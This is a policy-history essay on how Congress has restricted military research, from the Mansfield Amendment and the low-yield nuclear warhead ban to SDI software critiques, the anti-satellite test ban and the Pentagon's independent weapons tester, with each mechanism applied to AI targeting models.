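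The National Research Council also reports that ARPA's AI money for the three main universities did not stop "or even diminish much." What grew was the demand for interim reports and tangible results. The wider field was expanding. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* uses the membership of the main American professional group for AI, which roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and then reached 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership isn't money, and the famous laboratories may have suffered while everyone else grew. (The article also dates the restriction to 1973, more than three years too late, which makes the law look more closely tied to the troubles of the mid-1970s than it was.)

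On this evidence, the law changed how ARPA's AI researchers had to describe and defend their work more than how much money they got. Even that effect is hard to separate from the influence of Roberts and Rechtin, who were pressing for the same change before the law could have had much influence.

### Does a relevance test militarize research?

A law meant to limit the military's influence over science might increase it by making scientists prove their military usefulness. Before 1969, defense money came with unusual freedom. Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT, wrote that if the field was a servant of the military, it "enjoyed a wildly indulgent master." Section 203 required the military to allow researchers less of that freedom.

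Mansfield's side replied that researchers with no interest in weapons should get their money from a civilian agency. That would work only if the agency had enough money. Section 203 transferred none, and it could not guarantee that Congress would give NSF enough to replace what the Pentagon dropped. A mathematician who lost an Army grant and found no other therefore had a reason to look for a military application, or at least to claim one.

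Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) provide more recent evidence in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, a study of how the Pentagon asks academics for AI research. They started with 46,175 calls for proposals from the federal grants website and kept only the PDF files from the Pentagon, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They built a searchable database, grouped calls that recurred from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. They used the software to help decide what to read and based their findings on that reading.

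The study found that calls for "basic research" are full of battlefield uses. A 2024 fellowship call defines basic research as work without specific applications in mind, then immediately adds that it must relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for research on laser sensing suggests it could help with "field artillery targeting." The calls also tend to praise a technique and then name a flaw that only more research can fix. In 2017 and 2018, some calls criticized the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, and several prohibited it. By about 2020, the calls presented military AI as inevitable while still listing many of the same weaknesses. The study concludes that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid moral questions about where their work is going.

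This supports part of the objection. An applicant who reads these calls will learn to present a project as useful in war. But a call shows what an agency hopes to get, and Widder and colleagues did not examine the grants that followed. They picked out telling examples without counting how common they were, so the study gives no estimate of the share of calls that mention the battlefield. It also doesn't compare them with calls from before 1969, a comparison needed to blame a relevance law.

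The effect of the relevance test depends mostly on whether applicants change their research or only how they describe it. If a computer scientist adds a sentence about artillery to a project that was going ahead anyway, the test has neither made the work more military nor limited it. The Navy had a category for projects that needed only rewording, which suggests that this was common in 1970. Nobody seems to have measured how common it is now.

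### The ban on warheads under five kilotons

The second law came out of the 1991 Gulf War, when the Air Force had trouble destroying Iraqi bunkers. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, began a concept study of a small, precise nuclear warhead for aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*, the House Armed Services Committee objected that such warheads would "blur the distinction between conventional and nuclear conflict," would undercut American efforts to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons, and would add little now that conventional bombs were so accurate.

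Congress put the ban into the authorization act for fiscal 1994. It is known as the Spratt-Furse provision, after Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse. It prohibited the secretary of energy from conducting research and development "which could lead to the production" of a low-yield nuclear weapon that had not entered production by November 30, 1993. "Low-yield" meant less than five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

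The ban had three exceptions. The laboratories could design a testing device of under five kilotons, modify an existing weapon to make it safer or more reliable, and do research "to address proliferation concerns." The House and Senate negotiators said the last exception covered studying small weapons to understand what terrorists or other countries might build, to help with export controls, and to estimate the damage. Unlike Section 203, the ban applied whichever act supplied the money, and it had no expiry date.

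The ban set a clear yield limit, but it was unclear which research "could lead to" a low-yield warhead. A computer model or an experiment with metals might eventually lead to one if someone chose to use it that way. In 1999 the Energy Department's general counsel advised that the legality of a given activity was "highly fact dependent." The Senate Armed Services Committee then noted that a legal interpretation had raised doubts about whether the department could help the Pentagon study ways of attacking buried targets. In 2000 Congress expressly allowed the limited research needed for such a study.

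That episode is the best evidence for the "chilling effect" that the George W. Bush administration attributed to the law when it asked for repeal in 2003. It argued that the ban kept weapons scientists from exploring the full range of designs and made it harder to train new ones. There are reasons to doubt that the effect was large. Everet Beckner, who ran the weapons programs, testified that his agency did not need the repeal to carry out its plans for fiscal 2004, though he expected to need it later, as Kucia reported in *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research*. A separate study of a nuclear "earth penetrator", based on an existing bomb, was going ahead while the ban was in force. George Miller, a former senior weapons official at the Livermore laboratory, said that most of the low-yield ideas that would substantially reduce unintended damage had yields above five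 kilotons, which put them outside the ban.

There is also little evidence that the ban stopped much. The House committee told the department to end its concept study, and the laboratories built no new warhead of this kind. But the first Bush administration had already canceled the weapons then in development, and a moratorium on nuclear tests had begun in October 1992. In March 2004, after the repeal, a manager at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which by then ran the laboratories, said that the Pentagon had asked for no low-yield research and that no money was set aside for it. The lack of a request is stronger evidence that the ban had not been holding back a program.

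### What Congress kept

The repeal debate was largely about the stage of a weapon's development at which Congress should intervene. The government divides warhead development into phases, and Spratt-Furse had restricted work from phase 1, the concept. Phase 2 is a study of the program, and phase 2a produces a defined design with a cost estimate. In phase 3, engineers turn the design into something a factory can make, and spending rises sharply.

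Senator Jack Reed proposed to permit research but keep a ban on phase 3 and all later phases. Senator John Warner proposed to remove the ban and require Congress to authorize phase 3 specifically. Both men agreed on the Senate floor that an administration would need to get a prohibition lifted under Reed's version and get an authorization under Warner's. An authorization is much easier to get, since defense authorization acts pass every year. The Senate chose Warner's version by 59 votes to 38, and it became Section 3116 of the authorization act for fiscal 2004.

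Congress could still limit this work by cutting its funding, without having to define a yield or a purpose, and it did so at once. For fiscal 2004 it provided half of the $15 million requested for the earth penetrator and withheld $4 million of the $6 million for new warhead concepts until it received a report on the stockpile, according to Arms Control Today's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research*. It gave the penetrator nothing for fiscal 2005, and the administration dropped the project later that year.

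A broader rule also requires the administration to ask Congress specifically for money for any new or modified warhead, whatever its yield. But the Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads* (2018) points out a difficulty with the term "modified," which covers an existing warhead being changed to meet a different military requirement. Whether the rule applies may therefore depend on how officials describe the requirement, which reintroduces a purpose test.

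The control worked as designed in 2018, when the Trump administration wanted a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles and had to ask Congress for permission, which it gave. The act that gave permission also softened Section 3116, which now requires a specific request for funding instead of specific authorization, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Congress approved $65 million. Opponents introduced a bill to ban the warhead, including research on it, less than two weeks before that money became available (Defense Daily's *Dems Bill Would Ban Already-Funded Low-Yield Nuclear Warhead*), but the bill did not pass.

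### A stated purpose or a measured yield

A limit on yield is easier to check than a limit on purpose. A physicist who sees a warhead design can estimate its yield without relying on how the project's managers described it. Under Section 203, the Mansfield Amendment, a project's purpose was whatever the agency could plausibly certify, and the Navy dropped nearly nine percent of its projects while ARPA, applying the same wording, dropped none.

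The warhead ban restricted research that "could lead to" a weapon under five kilotons, so lawyers had to guess where an experiment might end up. The two laws probably led to opposite mistakes. Under the Mansfield Amendment, a manager who wrote a generous relevance statement kept the project and risked little, which encourages people to stretch the rule. A laboratory that guessed wrong about a warhead study had broken a federal law, so laboratories had reason to stay well away from the limit.

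### Trying both clauses on an AI targeting model

Suppose that a university team, paid by the Air Force, is training a model to find vehicles in drone video and rank them as possible targets. A member of Congress wants to restrict this research. Section 203 would be no help if copied word for word, because the project's relationship to a military function could hardly be more direct. The clause has to be turned around:

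> The secretary may not spend funds made available by this act on research that has a direct and apparent relationship to the selection of targets by artificial intelligence.

Some of the calls that Widder and colleagues collected can be used to test the clause. An Air Force call on "Autonomous Target Recognition", which includes passing target information from sensors to weapons, seems to fall under it. The Army's laser-sensing call is less certain, because it mentions artillery as one possible use, and the Army could delete that mention and fund the same research. A 2010 DARPA call for a "smart camera" would probably fall outside the clause because its stated purpose is surveillance. Yet software that can report a vehicle approaching a checkpoint already has much of the capability needed to pick out that vehicle as a target.

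"Selection" is the weakest word because the agency can say that an officer made the selection as long as the officer approved the model's result. The model might have detected a vehicle, classified it as military, put it at the top of a list or recommended a strike.

The alternative is a threshold:

> The secretary may not conduct research that could lead to the production of a targeting model above a stated level of capability.

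The member now needs a number that can set a limit for AI, as kilotons do for a bomb. The usual candidate is the amount of computation used in training. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, needs about 8 billion operations to process one picture and roughly three times that to learn from it. Training it with 90 passes through 1.28 million pictures takes about 3 × 10^18 operations, less than one 30-millionth of the reporting threshold. Training a vehicle detector for drones might take many times more operations and still fall far below the threshold. A limit low enough to cover the detector would also cover software that sorts holiday photographs.

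Accuracy seems more promising because it concerns the task, but it varies with the test, and the agency would choose the test. A model may recognize 95 percent of trucks in clear desert footage and far fewer in fog or among trees. A ban on accurate models would also be perverse, because it would leave the military free to develop the ones more likely to mistake a civilian's truck for a military one.

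The warhead ban's phrase "could lead to" is harder to apply to AI research than it was to warheads. Almost any progress in computer vision could lead to a better targeting model, so a strict reading would stop work on medical scans, while a loose one would stop nothing. The exception for studying other countries' weapons also suits AI poorly. A laboratory can analyze a foreign warhead on paper without owning one, but researchers who want to find out how an adversary's targeting model behaves may well build a working copy.

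A third way to write the clause would follow the 2003 compromise. Congress could leave the research alone and require a specific request before anyone adapts a targeting model for operational use, which avoids most of the guessing about where research might lead. This works for warheads because engineering development typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which an agency cannot easily hide in another budget line. But a military unit could copy and retrain a model without a separate development stage, using money from its ordinary operating budget. The clause would therefore have to name the act itself, such as connecting the model to live sensor feeds or to a weapon, and someone outside the program would need access to the system's records to find out whether it had happened.

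## Space weapons in the 1980s: outside scientists and a ban on tests

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as "Star Wars." Its planners wanted weapons in space and on the ground that could shoot down Soviet missiles at every stage of their flight. Outside scientists spent much of the next five years arguing about whether this could work. Meanwhile, Congress used a clause in a spending law to stop the Air Force from testing a much smaller space weapon, a missile for destroying satellites.

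### Software for a war that happens once

A missile is easiest to find and hit while its engines are burning, which lasts only several minutes. Its warheads then coast through space among decoys for 20 to 30 minutes, and the last chance to stop them may last only 40 seconds. These timings come from the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by SDI's own computing advisers. No human staff could direct a defense at that speed, so SDI depended on battle-management software. The software would have to detect launches, track missiles, distinguish warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons and determine which shots had hit.

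Engineers normally make such software reliable by trying it under real conditions and fixing what goes wrong. A realistic trial of SDI would have needed a mass attack by Soviet missiles, carrying decoys that Soviet engineers had designed to fool the system, so it could not have taken place before a war.

DARPA was planning a large AI program at the same time. Its *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for defense, and the program cost about $1 billion over ten years. The program began with three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing a group of warships around an aircraft carrier. DARPA's managers added these applications to satisfy generals and justify the program to Congress, as Finn and DuPont (2020) recount in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*.

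Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that grew out of discussions about nuclear war at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, opposed the plan. In 1984 three of its leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations," and that nobody should therefore rely on such systems for decisions that could have devastating consequences. JASON gave the Pentagon a similar warning about neural networks in 2017.

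CPSR's members worked from the military's planning documents and had no power over the Strategic Computing program. As a nonprofit, CPSR also could not lobby for particular laws. Many computer scientists supported the program, and *Strategic computing at DARPA*, a review in a leading computing journal, called it overscheduled but "basically sound." The program ran its course, and there is no sign that CPSR's criticism changed it.

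### Parnas and the Eastport report

SDI soon had a critic with much better access. David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and was cleared for military secrets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. The SDI office had chosen him as one of nine scientists to advise it on computing for battle management, at $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). He resigned on June 28, 1985, and submitted eight short essays explaining why.

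In the essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), Parnas said he had no objection to military research as such. He began with the general limits of testing software. An engineer who tests a bridge under a few loads can be fairly sure about the loads in between, because a small change in the load causes a small change in the bridge. Software lacks this continuity, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all. Programmers rely on trial and error. They release a program once they are finding new errors slowly enough, then repair it in use. Parnas described helicopters carrying programmers out to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

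SDI's designers could not know how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave, or which of their own satellites would survive to take part. They could not test the software realistically beforehand or repair it during a battle. This argument does not depend on the size of the program, although much of the public debate was about whether anyone could write ten million lines of correct code.

Parnas also considered techniques that might have rescued the project, including mathematical proofs of correctness. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Researchers have since verified much larger programs. His deeper objection was that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a reliable specification for an attack that the enemy had yet to design.

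He expected little from the AI of the day, which often relied on rules taken from human experts. Researchers added a new rule whenever the old ones failed, which made the programs hard to predict: "One never knows when the program will fail." He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy, in which case there was no expertise to copy.

In his last essay, he called for people outside the Pentagon to review how it managed research. He wrote that none of the panel's members had built real battle-management software and that all of them stood to profit if the program continued. In December he told a congressional committee that the country could never trust the software, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*.

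The rest of the panel delivered its report, named after the Eastport Study Group, that same month. The members had met for 17 days and discussed only unclassified information as a group. They criticized SDI's contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating battle management as an extra worth less than five percent of the total cost. But they concluded that engineers could develop the necessary software "within the next several years" if they designed the whole system around it.

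The panel favored a looser, decentralized design in which "battle groups" of satellites could act largely on their own, without a central file tracking every object in the sky. Two groups might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the panel found that the tight coordination needed to prevent this improved performance by only about 20 percent. Giving up that gain would let engineers test the system's parts separately and infer from the results how the whole would perform.

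The Eastport Study Group admitted that nobody could test a complete missile defense at full scale without fighting a war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. Planners trust those missiles because a type that hit its target in 16 of 20 tests should do about as well in a war, and because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's.

That reasoning holds only if the battle groups fail independently. Suppose a defense has 100 groups, each of which works 80 percent of the time. If they fail independently, between 70 and 90 of them will very probably work in an attack. But if all the groups run the same software, and there is a 20 percent chance that the enemy's decoys will fool it, then there is a 20 percent chance that every group will fail at once. Tests of a single group could produce the same figure of 80 percent in both cases.

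Parnas debated two panel members, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, at an event CPSR sponsored at MIT in 1985. In *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), the computer scientist Kevin Bowyer summarizes the exchange as "We can't test it" against "We can build it," and judges that Seitz did not refute Parnas. This is a little unfair to the panel, which proposed its design partly to make testing possible. But nobody could test how the groups would perform against an attack designed to defeat all of them.

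Other computer scientists disputed the critics' claims in a *Statement on SDI* (1985), preserved in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. They denied that computer science showed any "inherent limitations on software reliability" and accused the critics of exaggerating the relevance of their technical knowledge to support a political cause. Their main example was AT&T's successful telephone switching software, which had close to 50 million lines of code. The comparison is weak because telephone engineers could find errors during ordinary calls and then fix them.

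Part of the disagreement was about how good the defense had to be. Parnas took Reagan's stated goal literally and asked whether the country could rely on the system enough to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The Eastport panel expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. An imperfect defense might do that even if nobody in Washington knew how well it would work.

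### Two studies with access to secrets

The American Physical Society organized a study of SDI's most futuristic weapons, which would use lasers or particle beams. The Pentagon's research chief endorsed the idea, and the study group received classified information and help from the weapons laboratories. The group's chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on lasers, and Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser.

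The Scientist reported in *APS: Star Wars 'A Decade or More Away'* that the physicists found the technologies would have to improve by factors of 100 to a million or more. The physicists wrote that even "in the best of circumstances," learning enough to make an informed decision about such weapons would take at least a decade of intensive research. Gregory Canavan, whose 70-page paper Los Alamos published the following month, debated the findings with the two chairmen in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987).

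Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* describes the seven months it took to publish the report. On September 25, 1986, the group gave the SDI office more than 800 typed pages that its members considered unclassified. In December the office told them that roughly half was classified. They went through the text with officials paragraph by paragraph and rewrote the passages in question, often using their own calculations or published sources. Reviewers at the State Department, the Energy Department, the three armed services and the defense secretary's office then read the new version. The copy Patel received on March 21 lacked passages the group thought crucial. Officials restored some of them after negotiations, and the society released the report on April 23, 1987.

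By then the SDI office had shifted its emphasis to interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it, according to Physics Today's *Postscript* (1987), and the physicists had no mandate to study those. This strengthened one complaint from SDI's supporters. Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, objected that the society was drawing conclusions about the whole program from one class of weapons.

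Congress ordered a broader study from its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it had created in 1972 to advise members on technical questions. It asked for classified and unclassified versions of the report, and specifically for an analysis of the software. Parnas and Seitz both sat on OTA's advisory panel, along with executives from defense contractors and the physicist Richard Garwin. The SDI office's chief scientist was an invited observer.

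The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) was closer to Parnas's view of the software. The report found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically, losing at least 90 percent of its performance, the first time it was used in a real war. It noted that the long-distance telephone system had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. It also estimated that a first version of the defense might destroy anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them. SDI officials replied that they could manage the software problems and that the country had deployed other weapons without complete testing, including the Minuteman nuclear missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defense.

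OTA gave Congress the classified report at the end of August 1987, but the public did not get a version until May 1988, and it lacked the last three chapters. Those chapters covered how the Soviet Union might defeat or attack the system. OTA's staff believed the chapters contained nothing an adversary did not already know and wrote that the Pentagon's position "stifles rational public debate." They summarized the main conclusions at the front of the report and printed the chapters' tables of contents at the back. Members of Congress could still read the full analysis, but outside scientists could not check the reasoning on one of the program's weakest points. Staff at the SDI office helped push both reports through, so the main obstacle in the two reviews seems to have been the wider bureaucracy.

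Neither study stopped SDI. Congress kept funding the program, though with less money than its managers wanted, and plans for a large defense in space faded after the Soviet Union collapsed. The studies gave skeptical members of Congress technical grounds for spending less, but tight budgets and the end of the Cold War would explain the result almost as well.

### How Congress lost its technical office

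OTA had made enemies with an earlier paper on SDI. The Pentagon formally asked it to withdraw that paper, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, which accused OTA's staff of putting politics ahead of analysis and of releasing secrets. The dispute was about a decade old when OTA closed, so it was probably not the main reason it closed.

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994. They had promised a smaller government and began with Congress's own staff. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, and critics complained that its studies often arrived too late to help with a vote and duplicated work done elsewhere. Congress cut off OTA's funding, and the office closed in September 1995, even though a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, had overseen its work. Congress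 never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

Nothing replaced OTA for several years. Members of Congress relied on the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies and expert witnesses. GAO began writing a few technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. That team has assessed AI, among other subjects, and GAO's right to agency records helps it do so. But Congress had gone more than two decades without a large staff devoted to technology assessment, while software became central to nearly every weapon.

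### The anti-satellite missile

The Air Force's anti-satellite missile was far simpler than SDI. An F-15 fighter released it at high altitude, two rocket stages carried it into space, and a small homing vehicle then rammed the target. The Soviet Union already had a working anti-satellite weapon. The Reagan administration wanted one to deter attacks on American satellites and to threaten the Soviet satellites that could guide attacks on American ships and troops.

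In September 1985 an F-15 launched an anti-satellite missile from 38,100 feet and destroyed the American satellite Solwind 345 miles above the Earth, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Vought ASM-135A Anti-Satellite Missile*. Solwind had finished its main work but was still sending back data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* recounts that physicists at the Naval Research Laboratory were surprised to learn the next day that they had lost it.

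That December, Congress barred any test of the missile against an object in space through September 30, 1986. Members worried that the weapon would spur the Soviet program and make arms control harder. The Air Force had planned to fire at least two missiles at balloons in orbit that year. It now proposed two or three tests within the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*. The Air Force could still fire the missile at an empty point in space, but such a test could not show that it would hit a satellite.

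Congress renewed the ban for fiscal 1987 and again for fiscal 1988. In May 1987, in the White House's *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987), Reagan asked Congress to stop renewing the ban. By then the Air Force had hit a target in space once, and the Pentagon wanted three more such tests in 1988. The administration warned that any extension would prevent the United States from matching the Soviet capability. Reagan's officials had publicly committed themselves to the view that the weapon needed these tests, which is strong evidence that the ban was hurting the program, even though they were lobbying and had a motive to exaggerate the harm.

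The Air Force ended the program in March 1988. It had planned to deploy 112 missiles and 20 modified F-15s, but its contractor produced only 15 missiles, five of which were used in flight tests, according to the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security. *Antisatellite Systems*, a short history of such weapons, calls the missile a technical success and blames budget constraints and Congress's restrictions for the program's end. Air & Space Forces Magazine also mentions cost overruns and technical glitches. These causes are hard to separate, because a ban on tests delays a program and delays raise its cost. The ban alone might not have ended the program, but it made the missile's expense much harder to defend.

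The ban worked largely because the Air Force could not get around it by redescribing the project, as researchers had done under the Mansfield Amendment. A missile either hits an object in orbit or misses it, and a collision leaves debris that foreign radars can track. The Air Force could not skip the test either, since its own side insisted on more proof that the weapon worked. The money came from one budget line, so one clause could cover it. The ban also left laboratory research alone, so nobody had to guess which experiments "could lead to" a forbidden weapon, as scientists later did under the ban on low-yield warheads.

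The United States kept some ability to destroy satellites, because interceptors designed to hit warheads in space can also hit satellites. The Secure World Foundation calls this a latent capability. In 2008 the Navy used a modified missile-defense interceptor to destroy a failing American spy satellite. Missile defense had a separate purpose and budget, so a clause about the Air Force's missile did not cover it.

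### Missile-defense tests and the 1972 treaty

Congress also restricted tests within SDI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing or testing missile defenses based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading that would have allowed tests of such defenses if they used new technology, such as lasers. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee from 1987, reviewed the treaty's ratification record and concluded that the Senate had approved the stricter reading.

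The authorization act for fiscal 1988 and 1989 limited missile-defense money to tests that the SDI office had already described to Congress. The office had planned those tests to fit the stricter reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Congress kept similar limits in later years, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the stricter reading. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

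It is hard to say what this limit prevented, because it kept officials from planning bolder tests but did not cancel any on the SDI office's existing schedule. It was also easier to dispute than the anti-satellite ban, because the treaty covered missile-defense systems and their "components," and an agency could claim that an experimental sensor was too limited to count as a component.

### Looking for a comparable step in military AI

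To copy the ban on anti-satellite tests, a member of Congress would need to find a step in AI development that outsiders can see, that developers cannot skip and that has its own budget.

| Step | Can outsiders see it? | Can developers skip it? | Does it have its own budget line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a large general-purpose model | Partly, from the data center and its power use | Yes, by buying a finished model | Rarely, since companies usually pay |
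| Training a small targeting model | No | Sometimes, by adapting an existing one | Rarely |
| Trials on recorded or simulated data | No | Unlikely | Rarely |
| Live trial in which software chooses a target and fires | Yes, but not who chose the target | Unlikely for a new autonomous weapon | Often |
| Connecting a model to live sensors or weapons | Only from the system's records | No | Rarely |

Live trials of armed drones are the closest equivalent in military AI to anti-satellite tests. Few commanders would trust a drone that picks its own targets until they had seen it fly and shoot, and aircraft, munitions and time on a test range all cost money. But an observer would see the same explosion whether software or a human operator had chosen the target, and someone would have to read the system's logs to tell the difference. Outsiders would need the Pentagon's permission to inspect the drone's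 software, whereas Soviet radar operators could see for themselves that a satellite had broken up.

Software that only recommends targets to people may never need a live trial. Its developers can try it on recorded video, install it at a headquarters and improve it while officers use it. Parnas thought software became reliable through this kind of repair in the field, and a targeting tool in daily use can get plenty of it. But the first realistic test may be a real strike, and Congress may hear about it only afterward.

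A ban on live trials could also leave the military with an untested AI weapon in service if its leaders were willing to deploy one without complete testing. The ban worked against the anti-satellite missile because the administration was unwilling to rely on a weapon it had barely tested, but SDI's officials defended deploying a system without complete testing. Congress could instead forbid deployment until the AI weapon had passed operational testing, meaning trials with ordinary troops under realistic conditions. The testers would need access to the software's records and the freedom to report that the weapon had failed.

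## The independent weapons tester: DOT&E from 1983 to 2026

Since 1983 the Pentagon has had an office that must tell Congress whether new weapons work. Its head, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, a name also used for the office), oversees the armed services' operational testing. The office is only partly external because it belongs to the Pentagon, but it does not answer to the people who develop or buy the weapons.

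### A law the Pentagon did not want

American troops in Vietnam died holding jammed M16 rifles. The military knew about the rifle's problems but rushed to issue it without fixing them, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* By the early 1980s, the Army was buying the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun that performed badly in tests. At a 1982 demonstration, its computer reportedly aimed the guns at the stand where visiting officers sat.

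Each service tested its own weapons, and the Pentagon official who supervised the tests worked for the under secretary in charge of developing the weapons. Pentagon leaders objected that a separate test office was unnecessary. The Senate voted for one by 91 to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The director's post then stayed empty until 1985.

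The president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director reports directly to the secretary of defense, can see any Pentagon record the job requires, and sends Congress an annual report without needing other officials' agreement.

For the largest programs, the law also requires the director to approve the plan for operational testing before it begins. The service's own testers then run the trials, mostly without help from the contractor. Before the Pentagon can move from small early batches to full-rate production, the director must tell the secretary and the defense committees whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is "effective" (does its job in combat) and "suitable" (reliable, safe and practical to maintain). In 1986 Congress added live-fire tests, which show how well vehicles and crews survive being hit. The Army had allegedly misled lawmakers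 about its Bradley fighting vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

CNN noted that the director cannot stop a program. The secretary can read a damning report and buy the weapon anyway, so the office's influence depends on who else reads the report. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, called the office "the hammer" because services that test poorly know that Congress will hear about it.

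### The Osprey, the Sergeant York and missile defense

The Marine Corps' MV-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an airplane. By 1999 it had been flying for ten years, and its makers were producing it in small numbers. Navy testers and Marine crews ran its operational evaluation from November 1999 to July 2000. In April 2000, during a practice evacuation in Arizona, an Osprey descended too fast, lost lift on one side and crashed, killing all 19 Marines aboard.

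The Navy's testers still judged the Osprey effective and suitable. DOT&E agreed that it was effective, but reported in November 2000 that it was unsuitable, largely because it was unreliable and hard to maintain. The Navy had not yet approved full production when another Osprey crashed in December, killing four Marines. A hydraulic line had failed, and a software fault then made the aircraft uncontrollable as the pilots tried to recover.

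The Marines grounded the Osprey, and engineers redesigned its hydraulics and flight software. After new trials in 2005, DOT&E found it effective and suitable, and the Pentagon approved full production that September. The crashes might well have forced a redesign even without DOT&E. But the office had recorded its objection before the second crash, and had contradicted the Navy's own testers just as the Navy was about to decide.

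The Sergeant York offers clearer evidence of influence. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it in August 1985, after the new office had overseen its tests. The Army had spent about $1.8 billion on a program meant to deliver 618 guns. Weinberger said publicly that the tests had shown only marginal improvements over existing weapons, and that these improvements were not worth the further cost.

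DOT&E's warning did not stop the deployment of missile defenses. In 2002 President George W. Bush decided to field long-range interceptors in Alaska and California within two years. DOT&E warned in January 2004 that it was unclear what capability the system would have demonstrated by then. The Pentagon installed the first interceptors that year anyway. In the next two flight tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch. The administration kept the deployed interceptors in their silos, arguing that a limited defense was better than none and that it could improve the system while it was in service.

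### Why the testers arrive late

An operational test needs a weapon that troops can use, so it comes after years of research and development. By then the government has spent most of the development money and the contractor has hired its workforce, which makes a bad result hard to act on. The Osprey's developers planned to fly rapid descents under 103 sets of conditions, but they flew only 33 before the operational trials began. Those flights were developmental testing, which engineers use to find design faults, and DOT&E did not control them.

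The law keeps the director out of developmental testing because officials who help shape a design will find it harder to condemn that design later. As a result, the office sees very little early research. A DARPA project that teaches drones to recognize vehicles would normally reach DOT&E only after a service had turned it into a weapon program, and perhaps not even then.

Involving testers earlier does not necessarily give them a say in the design. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which bring in testers at the start and test repeatedly as a product develops. It found that the policies covering most weapons spending largely left these practices out. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. By August 2026 neither the Pentagon nor the services had addressed any of them,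 according to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

DOT&E oversees few of the programs in the Pentagon's "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and quick purchases. The law does not expressly put these programs under the office, but Congress gave it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Scanlon reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) that the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 by February 2026. The office's action officers, who each assess a set of programs, worried that the services could use the fast route to avoid required tests, but did not say that this had already happened.

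### A model that keeps changing

DOT&E had begun to prepare for AI before its staff shrank. Its 2022 strategy included new ways to test weapons that change over time, and in December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on how to conduct operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DOT&E's reliability findings changed the Osprey program, but there is still no well-known case in which its findings about a weapon's AI changed a program.

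The 1983 law is based on the assumption that troops test the same weapon the factory will build. The Osprey's first evaluation lasted about eight months. In that time, a developer who retrained a targeting model every month would have replaced it several times.

Suppose a model makes no serious error in 300 independent trials. A model that failed one time in 100 would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing so well (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so testers could be fairly confident that the true failure rate was below 1 percent, but only for the version they tested. Retraining a model to recognize trucks in snow may make it worse at recognizing them in sand, and nobody can tell by reading the new file. Rerunning the old trials after each update will catch some of the damage, though developers who know the trials may tune the model to pass them.

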